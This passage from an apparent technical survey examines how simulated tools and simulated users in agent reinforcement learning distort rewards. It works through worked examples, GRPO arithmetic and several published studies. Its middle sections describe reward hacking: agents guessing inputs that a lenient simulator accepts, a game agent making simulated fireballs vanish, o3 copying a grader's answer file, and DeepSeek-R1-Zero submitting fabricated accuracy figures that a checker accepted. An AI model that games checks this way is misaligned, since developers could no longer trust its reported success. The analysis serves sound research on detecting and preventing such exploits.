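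A checker doesn't solve the problem if a language model keeps the records. Suppose the model lists the changes to Dana's account after each call, and ordinary code compares the result with the goal. The agent mistakenly asks to cancel order 4417, but the model's context includes Dana's wish to cancel her lamp, which is order 4471, so the model marks that order as cancelled and refunds her. The database matches the goal, and the checker gives a reward of 1. In another rollout, the agent cancels the right order but the model leaves out the refund, so the checker gives a reward of 0.

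Forgotten changes could be the more common problem, since the models Liu and colleagues tested as simulators got the complete new state right for at most 23% of the calls that changed it. They warn that such errors corrupt training without anyone noticing, but they didn't test agents trained on the simulators' output.

If a simulator gives an agent false information, training can reward the wrong behaviour even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose that 30% of the documents in a system like ZeroSearch are false, and that an agent that reads them carefully answers correctly 90% of the time when the document is true and never when it is false. That agent succeeds in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of rollouts. An agent that ignores the documents and answers from memory, correctly 65% of the time, earns more, so training favours ignoring the search results. If the search engine returned only true pages,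 the careful reader would earn more, with 90% of its answers correct compared with 65% from memory.

### How many wrong rewards can training tolerate?

Suppose a certain behaviour does the task in a fraction $p$ of rollouts. The scorer wrongly rewards a fraction $a$ of the failures and wrongly withholds the reward from a fraction $b$ of the successes. With a reward of 1 or 0, the behaviour earns on average

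$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a behaviour that succeeds 30% of the time receives an average reward of 0.41, and one that succeeds 60% of the time receives 0.62. The better behaviour still receives more, but the simulator's mistakes shrink the gap from 0.30 to 0.21, so it takes about twice as many rollouts to tell the two apart reliably.

The better behaviour earns more on average as long as $a + b$ is below 1, even if the scorer rewards 40% of failures and rejects 40% of successes. If $a + b$ equals 1, every behaviour earns the same, and above 1 the worse behaviour earns more. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every behaviour.

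Even when the better behaviour earns more, much of the reward can go to failures. If the agent succeeds in 5% of rollouts and the scorer rewards 10% of its failures, about two-thirds of the rewarded rollouts are false successes. With the same scorer, that share falls to 2.4% once the agent succeeds in 80% of rollouts. A lenient simulator, like a loose checker, therefore does the most harm on hard tasks and early in training.

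### When guessing earns more than looking up

Leniency usually does not apply equally to every behaviour. Suppose Dana asks the agent to cancel "the lamp I bought last week". If the agent looks up her orders, it cancels the right one 80% of the time. In the other 20% of rollouts, it runs out of steps before cancelling anything, and the scorer correctly gives no reward. If the agent guesses the order number instead, it is right 10% of the time.

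Let $q$ be the fraction of wrong numbers that the simulator accepts, and assume that the judge believes every confirmation. Guessing then earns $0.1 + 0.9q$ on average, against 0.8 for looking up. Guessing wins when

$$0.1 + 0.9q > 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78.$$

If the simulator accepts 95% of wrong numbers, an agent that switches from looking numbers up to guessing them raises its average reward from 0.80 to about 0.96, but its true success rate falls from 80% to 10%. A developer who watches only the training reward would see steady improvement.

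Guessing earns more because the simulator accepts most wrong guesses but no failed lookups. If failed lookups also ended in wrong order numbers, and the simulator accepted these just as often, looking up would earn $0.8 + 0.2q$, which is more than guessing earns for any $q$ below 1. The agent would keep looking up orders even with a very lenient simulator, though it would learn more slowly.

Nobody appears to have measured $q$ for simulated tools in training. It probably depends on what information the simulator has. Liu and colleagues' models had the stored records and correctly left them unchanged after calls that should fail, but a simulator without a list of Dana's orders may accept nearly any order number of the right length.

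GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing the rollouts within a group. If the agent attempts Dana's task eight times and succeeds twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. If simulator errors make two of the six failures look like successes, the scorer rewards four rollouts, and both figures become 0.5.

| Rollouts | Advantage with correct rewards | Advantage with two false successes |
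|---|---|---|
| Two true successes | +1.73 | +1 |
| Two failures that the simulator hides | −0.58 | +1 |
| Four other failures | −0.58 | −1 |

The update now reinforces the two hidden failures as strongly as the two true successes, which can teach the agent to repeat those mistakes. It also penalizes the other four failures more heavily, and these may include rollouts where the agent sensibly looked up the order and ran out of steps. If the simulator had hidden all six failures, the rewards would have been equal, and the rollouts would have wasted computing time without teaching the agent anything.

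### Random and systematic errors

Random errors, such as a judge misreading a tenth of transcripts regardless of what the agent did, mostly average out over many rollouts and only slow learning. But when a particular action triggers an error that raises the reward, training makes the agent take that action more often, so the error also becomes more common.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, give a mathematical version of this distinction. Their agents write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. Running each program takes a separate sandbox and real processor time, so they have a language model read the program and predict its score. If $r$ is the score that the program would really get, the predicted score for a rollout $\tau$ is

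$$\hat{r}(\tau) = r(\tau) + \beta(\tau) + \xi(\tau).$$

The bias $\beta$ is the error that would remain if the model predicted the same program's score many times and someone averaged the results. The noise $\xi$ is the rest, which varies from one prediction to the next and averages zero. Under some simplifying assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that after $T$ training steps the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one by at most

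$$\varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2),$$

where $B$ is the largest bias and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. The first term shrinks as training continues. A developer can reduce the effect of noise by making smaller updates or comparing more rollouts per group. Neither more training nor smaller updates reduces the bias term, and Yang and colleagues conclude that bias caps the score the agent can reach. Strictly, the formula limits only what they can guarantee, and an agent may do better than its guarantee.

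The proof also shows that bias does no harm when every rollout in a group shares it. If the model overrates every program for a task by 0.1, the group average also rises by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. Bias affects the update only when it differs between rollouts of the same task, as when a simulator hides failures in rollouts that guess but not in rollouts that look things up.

Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on competitions not used in training. The scores are average leaderboard percentiles from programs that were actually run.

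| Source of the training reward | MLE-Dojo, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 4B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| Real execution | 15.2 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and some execution, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 | 25.3 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and some execution, corrected | 16.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

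Training on predictions alone helped, but the improvement was 29% to 44% smaller than with real execution. For the last two rows, Yang and colleagues also ran the programs in about a tenth of the groups. To correct the bias, they used these results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. To reduce the noise, they gave the executed groups more weight in the update. Correcting the bias alone added 2.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected mixture, and reducing the noise alone added 0.9 to 1.7. Agents trained with both methods outperformed those trained on real execution, and their training took less than a third of the computing time.

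The curve cannot correct every bias, because its only input is the predicted score. If a guess and a lookup both receive a predicted score of 1, the curve gives them the same corrected score. Yang and colleagues' proof that the bias disappears assumes that programs of equal true quality receive the same predicted score on average. This resembles the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every behaviour, which fails under exploitation. The executed groups still offer some protection, because a guess receives its true reward in them and their weight increases when predicted and real scores diverge.

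Making a simulator more consistent can turn its random errors into systematic ones. Suppose a simulated tool wrongly accepts order 4417 in half of the rollouts. The agent cannot rely on that error until a record such as SynthAgent's list preserves the lenient answer and the tool starts repeating it.

### An agent trained inside a learned video game

The best-known demonstration of simulator exploitation is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). In a task based on the video game *Doom*, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

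In one experiment, researchers recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent that moved at random, then used them to train a neural network to predict the next frame in compressed form and whether the agent would die. They trained a new agent entirely inside this network, in place of the game, and then tested it in the real game.

In early experiments, the agent found a way to cheat by moving so that, in some rollouts, the simulated monsters never fired. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Movement has neither effect in the real game. The network had only learned to predict frames that resembled its training data, and the agent had found movements for which its predictions were wrong.

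Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five settings of the simulator's temperature, which controls its randomness, and compared the agents' average scores inside and outside the simulator.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator did worst in the real game, where an agent that moved at random averaged 210. *World Models* (2018), the longer first version of the paper, explains that at the lowest temperature the simulated monsters failed to shoot, no matter what the agent did. The agent was not really cheating in this case, since every way of moving earned close to the maximum and training did not favor one over another. A shop tool that accepts every order number would have the same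 effect. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation, because the agent's own movements caused the error.

Raising the temperature made the fireballs less predictable and the tricks less reliable. At 1.15 the agent scored lower in the simulator but solved the real game. At 1.30 the simulator became so hard that the agent learned less. Random error helped here because it kept the agent from relying on systematic error. It is unclear whether this would also work for simulated tools. A higher temperature might change the wording of a confirmation more than the decision to give one, and it would bring back the contradictions between rollouts that SynthAgent's list is meant to prevent.

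The agent in the experiment also had an unusual advantage because it could read the simulator's internal memory. An agent that calls simulated tools sees only text, but it may be able to influence the simulator in another way, since a simulator like Simia's reads the whole conversation. If the agent has written that order 4417 is Dana's lamp, the simulator may treat this as fact and confirm the cancellation. An agent could learn to make such claims because they earn reward, without intending to deceive.

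### Do agents exploit simulated tools in practice?

There appears to be no controlled evidence that language model agents learn to exploit simulated tools during training. A direct test would train an agent on simulated replies while running the same calls through real code, without showing the agent the real results. If the simulated reward kept rising and the true success rate did not, the agent would be exploiting the simulator. Such a test needs a working version of the tool, which developers who choose simulation usually lack.

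In their survey, Li and colleagues nevertheless treat a related problem, *coverage drift*, as well established. It occurs when the agent moves into situations the simulator was not built for and the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment. As evidence, they cite systems designed to avoid the problem, but no measurement of how often it occurs.

A simulator plausibly makes more mistakes when an agent goes beyond the experience or prompt it was built on. The network in the *Doom* experiment was trained only on random play, and *World Models* notes that in harder tasks an agent reaches some parts of the world only after it has become skilled. A simulator trained on a beginner's experience has no data on those parts. A prompted simulator is limited by the material in its prompt. For instance, an agent that explores beyond Simia's reference conversation will receive more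 invented replies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* similarly reports that without a sufficiently detailed description of the starting state, its simulations become less accurate and the agents gain less from training.

*World Models* proposes alternating between the two kinds of training. The agent collects new experience in the real environment, the simulator learns from it, and the agent then trains in the improved simulator. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does something similar for agents that propose machine-learning experiments. A language model predicts how well each proposal will work. The system then runs a few of the proposals with the highest predictions and adds the results to the records that the model reads. Testing these proposals is a sensible use of limited execution time because overrated proposals collect at the top of the ranking, but it will not find good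 proposals that the model has underrated.

Training on simulated rewards can improve an agent despite the risk that it learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, one language model both simulated the office tools and scored the rollouts, which should make exploitation easy. Yet the agent's success rate on two-application tasks rose from 57.8% to 64.7% with simulated tools, compared with 60.8% after training in the real environment. On three-application tasks, it rose from 27.3% to 34.5% with simulated tools and to 28.6% with real ones. *SWE-World* reports that its larger agent resolved 52.0% of software issues before reinforcement learning on simulated rewards and 55.0% afterwards.

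These agents' scores improved, so they cannot have learned only tricks. But they may also have picked up bad habits that a final score would not reveal. Simia's training also lasted only 64 steps, and a longer run would give the agent more chances to find the simulator's weak points.

### The same failure in environments that run code

The direct observations of agents exploiting their training environment come from environments that execute code. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents to repair or write parts of software projects. During training and later evaluation, some agents found existing solutions instead of writing their own. One used a standard command to look through the project's version history and retrieved the official fix. Another copied a finished implementation from a folder left over from an earlier build. The code passed the tests because it was correct, so even an accurate checker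 would have given the full reward.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often finished models take such shortcuts. The benchmark gives an agent a realistic job with several steps, records every command and file access, and recalculates the correct result outside the agent's reach. In one task, which required finding certain entries in a large log, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file. The checker accepted them. This is the equivalent, in an executable environment, of the false confirmation for order 4417, except that the hidden recalculation exposed it.

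Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned more by imitation afterwards, had exploits in 0.6% of runs. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because all of the two models' later training differed and Thaman did not observe it.

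Executing the tools therefore does not prevent exploitation, but it makes exploits easier to find and remove. Thaman could identify them from records of commands and files, and closing off the shortcuts reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%) without lowering the success rate. *Maco-RL* removed the revealing version history, leftover builds and duplicate code, and protected the test files from changes.

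A simulated tool has no real file to delete, and a developer who can't compare its reply with the real tool's may not notice when it falsely confirms a deletion. Telling the simulator to be stricter may make it reject valid calls as well as invalid ones.

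## How closely does a simulated user resemble a person?

A simulated user can make the reward inaccurate even when the tools run as real code and a checker inspects the final database. In tau-bench, if the language model playing the customer departs from its instruction, the checker still grades the agent against the original request.

Suppose a simulated Dana has instructions to get her lamp order cancelled and to give details only when the agent asks for them.

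| Error | What the simulated Dana does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing too much | Gives order number 4471 in her first message | The agent earns 1 without having to find the order |
| Changing the request | Asks for a later delivery date instead of a cancellation | The agent does as she asks and earns 0 |
| Agreeing to a wrong action | Accepts when the agent offers to exchange the lamp | The agent earns 0 for a mistake that a person might have stopped |
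| Ending early | Confirms the cancellation and leaves before the agent calls the tool | The agent earns 0 although its next call would have been right |

If Dana leaves early in only some rollouts of a task, GRPO penalises the agent's actions in those rollouts and reinforces the same actions in the others.

Sierra found such errors in its own tests of tau2-bench. In one retail conversation, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated customer confirmed, said thank you and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the change. In an airline conversation, the simulated customer had instructions to ask for a human agent if her outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent told her the flight was unavailable and offered to look for others, she accepted the offer instead of asking for a human.

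These errors may account for a large share of failures. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed tau-bench conversations with simulated users and attributes 18 of the failures to the simulated user alone. In training, the agent would have received a reward of 0 for each of those 18.

### The same tasks with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares simulated customers with human ones on tau-bench's 165 tasks. First, 451 adults living in the United States played the customer. They read the task instructions, chatted with an agent run by GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey afterwards. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which also made it possible to measure how much one group of people differed from another. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

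The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who cooperate too readily and give complete information early. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
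|---|---|---|
| Contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added, before the agent could ask again, that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o needed three. In another task, the agent kept finding the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just identified as a different trip.

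The researchers combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each feature of the customer's behaviour, they compare the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For messages of three words or fewer, GPT-4o scores $100 \times 2/30 \approx 7$. Averaging such figures gives four scores, for communication style, sharing of information, clarification and reaction to errors. The index is the average of these four scores and two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people and how closely the simulator's survey ratings match human ones.

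DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer and more capable models often scored lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

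A simulator can reproduce the agent's success rate without resembling a customer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the user, the agent's success rates differed from those with human users by an average of 8.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. Success rates differed by the same amount between groups of human users, yet Claude's overall index was only 60.3.

The researchers also tried to fix the behaviour by changing the prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional messages became rarer rather than more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

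These comparisons may understate the gap between simulated users and real customers. The participants were playing a role, whereas real customers have their own problems to solve. The researchers also used a language model to screen out conversations in which a participant had played the role badly, but an agent in real use has to deal with confusing customers too.

### Kinder ratings than people give

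Some systems also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. When GPT-5.1 and the participants answered the same survey about the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the experience more favourably. Its average ratings were 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than the participants did, by 0.15 points.

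The simulated ratings were uniformly positive, so they would do little to distinguish a conversation that people liked from one that annoyed them. This is a more serious problem than a bonus that every rollout in a group shares, which does no harm under GRPO.

People also judged success differently from tau-bench's checker. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. An agent trained only on the checker's reward therefore gets little information about what customers think of it. Some of tau-bench's answer keys are wrong, but customers' opinions wouldn't necessarily be a better reward, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, or unhappy with an agent that was right to refuse one.

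### Which people?

The participants in that study were mostly native English speakers from one country. *Lost in Simulation* covers a wider range of people but a narrower range of tasks. It recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most of the groups it compared. Each person handled four of 18 retail tasks from tau-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States.

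Although the averages differ only slightly, simulation substantially underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people.

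Part of the first result may be a statistical effect of how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Similarly, some tasks with five successes may have been harder than they looked. This effect is a less natural explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, because the agent is as likely to have been unlucky as lucky on tasks in the middle of the scale.

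The simulator's accuracy also depended on who the people were. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34. The gap is the average absolute difference, across the six difficulty levels, between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people.

| Participants | Gap, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, white speakers of Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
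| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The difference in success between the two American groups was statistically significant, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, while the differences between countries were not. Overall, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers'. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the researchers selected the groups by both race and dialect, the study cannot fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

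A prompt that brings the simulated user closer to one group can move it away from another. Telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city reduced the gap for India by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

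The agent's success rate also depended on which language model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer were in between. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated user could therefore mistake a more helpful customer for a better agent.

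### Keeping to the instructions

A simulated user can follow its instructions without resembling a person, and vice versa. A model that says only what its instructions allow, in polished sentences, follows them but doesn't sound like a typical customer. A person who gets a detail wrong behaves naturally but makes the checker's goal unreachable. *Lost in Simulation* reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the person alone for 28, compared with 18 for the simulated user.

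*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures only whether the simulated user follows its instructions. Seven language models played the customer in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from the tau-bench family, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions and the general rules for simulated users into a few specific criteria. A second model checked the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations.

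The customer passes a conversation only if it meets every criterion that applies. If $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, the User Fidelity Score over $N$ conversations is

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\mathbb{1}[c_{ij}\text{ passes}].$$

This standard is strict. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a model that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 0.84. Of the seven models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.86, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest, at 0.60.

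With nothing changed but the customer, the agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Among the conversations in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% contained at least one violation by the customer. Jain and Sandhu found that the two main kinds of violation affected the reward very differently:

- *Goal deviation*, which includes abandoning the request, accepting an insufficient result and stopping too soon, occurred 134 times. It lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 percentage points on average.
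- *Premature disclosure* occurred 480 times and lowered the success rate by only about 4 points on average. In more than half of the comparisons, the agent did better when the customer gave away too much.

The rules require every simulated user to wait until the agent asks for information, but one telecom customer began, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent solved the problem and earned the full reward without having to establish who was calling.

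In successful conversations, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulated customer revealed too much. The direction was the same for all seven models. Customers may overshare more in some kinds of task than in others, so these figures may partly reflect differences between tasks. In training, though, successful rollouts with oversharing would earn the same reward as those in which the agent gathered the information itself. A developer who chose a simulated user based on the agent's reward would also miss the problem. In telecom, the agent earned a reward of 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but their fidelity scores were 0.47 and 0.74, respectively.

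These scores depend on one model that both wrote and applied the criteria, and only one of the two researchers checked a sample by hand. The researchers also compared some of the model's judgements with a record of the telecom customers' actions. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer had failed to make a required change to the phone, and the model had flagged no problem in 23 of those.

This study and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* have no language models in common, so their results don't yet show whether models that follow instructions well also tend to resemble people.

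### A customer with a phone

tau2-bench's telecom tasks try to make the customer more reliable by giving it tools and a stored state. The simulated user has a mock phone, which is a small program with its own database and 30 functions. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer calls a function and reads the answer. If the agent asks it to turn off airplane mode, another function changes the phone's settings. The agent has separate tools for the company's records, and some of its actions affect the phone, such as enabling roaming on the customer's line. At the end, code checks whether the phone works.

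An ordinary simulated user has only written instructions, so it may invent answers to questions they don't cover. The mock phone stores the answers to many of these questions. The model also has less text to remember and interpret, because the fault is already in the phone's settings.

To test the design, Sierra had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Of these, 100 were from the airline tasks, 50 from retail and 50 from telecom. The table gives the customer's errors per 100 conversations.

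| Error | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules for taking turns | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Inventing or misstating a detail | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaving out a required request | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Ending the conversation early | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| All errors | 47 | 40 | 16 |
| Errors that made success impossible | 13 | 12 | 6 |

The phone seems to have worked as its designers intended, since no telecom customer invented a detail or left out a request. But it could not prevent customers from ending the conversation too early, and in all eight telecom errors the customer did so before the agent had transferred them to a human colleague.

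Telecom's overall improvement over retail is less impressive than the totals suggest. More than half of the retail errors were violations of turn-taking rules, which usually did no damage. Without them, retail would have 18 errors per 100 conversations, close to telecom's 16. The comparison of serious errors is based on six retail conversations and three telecom ones, so the difference could be due to chance.

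In Jain and Sandhu's results, all seven simulated users had their lowest fidelity scores in telecom, mostly because a mock phone doesn't stop a customer from volunteering information. The customer can also skip the phone altogether. In one conversation, Gemma-26B claimed to be turning off airplane mode but didn't call the function, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. Still, the agent's reward varied by only 13 percentage points across simulated customers in telecom, compared with 28 in airline and 30 in retail. Tying the user to a stored state seems to do more for the consistency of the reward than for the fidelity of the conversation.

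### A customer with a short list of answers

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) restrict the simulated user much more in *AppWorld-UL*. They argue that tau-bench's simulated users have so much freedom to steer and end the conversation that it is hard to tell whether the agent or the user caused a failure. Their benchmark adds a user to AppWorld, a set of working everyday applications with hand-written tests. They made its 516 tasks by altering existing ones by hand so that the agent has to ask the user for something.

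In one task, the user wants the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but the account contains two of them. The simulated user is a language model with a list that contains one question (which note to attach) and its answer. When the agent sends a message, the model identifies which question on the list the message matches, then gives the answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else.

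With this design, the choice of language model for the simulated user made little difference to the agent's score. The same GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong.

The contrast with the other studies is real but smaller than it first appears. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the agent's average scores, calculated the same way for each study.

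| Study | User models | Agent's scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Simulation* | 4 | 67.0–75.9% | 3.5 points |
| *UserProxyBench* | 7 | 64.4–79.6% | 4.9 points |
| *AppWorld-UL* | 3 | 39.2–44.5% | 2.2 points |

Testing more models tends to widen the range of scores, and Chen and colleagues tested only three, all from OpenAI. In *UserProxyBench*, half of the range comes from one weak simulated customer, GPT-5.4-mini. Without it, the scores would run from 72.0% to 79.6%.

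AppWorld-UL's design probably explains much of the remaining difference. Its simulated user never starts or ends the conversation. The agent has the main request from the start and usually needs only one to three answers, so the user has few chances to forget a condition or reveal something too early.

The scores are stable even though the user's answers matter. The agent's success rate fell from 41.8% to 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything, and rose to 78.1% when the agent received all the answers in advance. A user who revealed too much could therefore greatly inflate the results, although oversharing barely changed the reward in *UserProxyBench*, which used the same agent model. The likely reason for the difference is that the need to ask who is calling is obvious in customer service, while much of the difficulty in AppWorld-UL is recognizing that a question is needed.

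This reliability is little evidence that the simulated users resemble people. Chen and colleagues judged whether a person with the same list might have given each reply, but no one with a problem of their own took part. An AppWorld-UL user also never complains, loses patience or leaves, and it makes only the mistakes its designers wrote in. For example, one user asks to return everything from the last 32 orders, then corrects the number to four when the agent points out that there are fewer than 32.

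## What do agents learn from training with a simulated user?

An agent trained with a simulated user may learn to serve customers in general, or only to handle the one language model that plays the customer. The training reward can be the same in both cases, so researchers have to test the trained agent with a different user to tell which it has learned.

### Fitting one user too closely

In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the tools run as real code, and the database enforces each company's rules by rejecting forbidden changes. An attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the goal. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user.

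Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, changing only the temperature of the simulated user. At a temperature of 0.1, a language model nearly always writes the most probable next word, so the agent gets similar replies to similar questions. At 1.0, the replies vary more. They tested both agents on tau2-bench during training, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 playing the customer in separate tests. They published the results as curves, without exact scores.

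| | Trained with the user at 0.1 | Trained with the user at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stable | Stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Retail score peaks around step 600 to 700, then falls sharply | Stable or improving, and higher in the end |

In the *Doom* experiment too, the agents that scored best in the least random simulator did worst in the real game. The scorer checked a real database, so the agent trained with a simulated user had completed the tasks that earned it reward, unlike an agent rewarded because a simulated tool falsely confirmed success. But it had learned to complete them in ways that depended on one model's replies.

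Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that the simulator gave extra hints or more favourable answers. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the agent had grown used to one style of reply and lost the ability to handle others. Checking the conversations for hints that only DeepSeek-V3.2 gives would help show which explanation is right.

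The fall came late, so a developer who stopped at step 500 would have missed it.

As remedies, Zeng and colleagues propose using several models as the user, giving them varied personalities, adding mistakes and interruptions, and setting harder tasks. The only remedy they tested was a higher temperature. They trained their main agent at a temperature of 1.0, and it completed 79.5% of tau2-bench's tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 again played the customer in that test, while many of the systems they compared it with were tested with GPT-4.1.

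No people took part in the experiment. It shows that an agent can lose skill with one language model while keeping it with another, but a person may behave differently from both. The agent trained at 1.0 could still rely on habits the two models share, such as answering every question politely and in full.

### Does a more capable user train a better agent?

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight environments in which the agent has to get something from a user. In one, it guesses what the user is thinking of. In another, it discovers a traveller's preferences before booking, and a third uses the tasks from tau-bench. A language model writes the user's replies, while fixed rules track the agent's progress and assign rewards along the way. The agents first imitated dialogues in which GPT-4o had played both roles, then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the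 user. GPT-4o played the user in the tests.

The largest differences came from how the rewards of a conversation were added up. If $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, the simplest score for a rollout is the sum of all $r_j$. The alternative counts later rewards for less:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two rollouts both find the answer and earn a reward of 1, one on turn 3 and the other on turn 10. The plain sum gives both of them 1, so GRPO can't tell them apart. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they score 0.81 and 0.39, and the agent learns to prefer the shorter conversation. This change raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.57 for an agent with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.53 for one with 4 billion.

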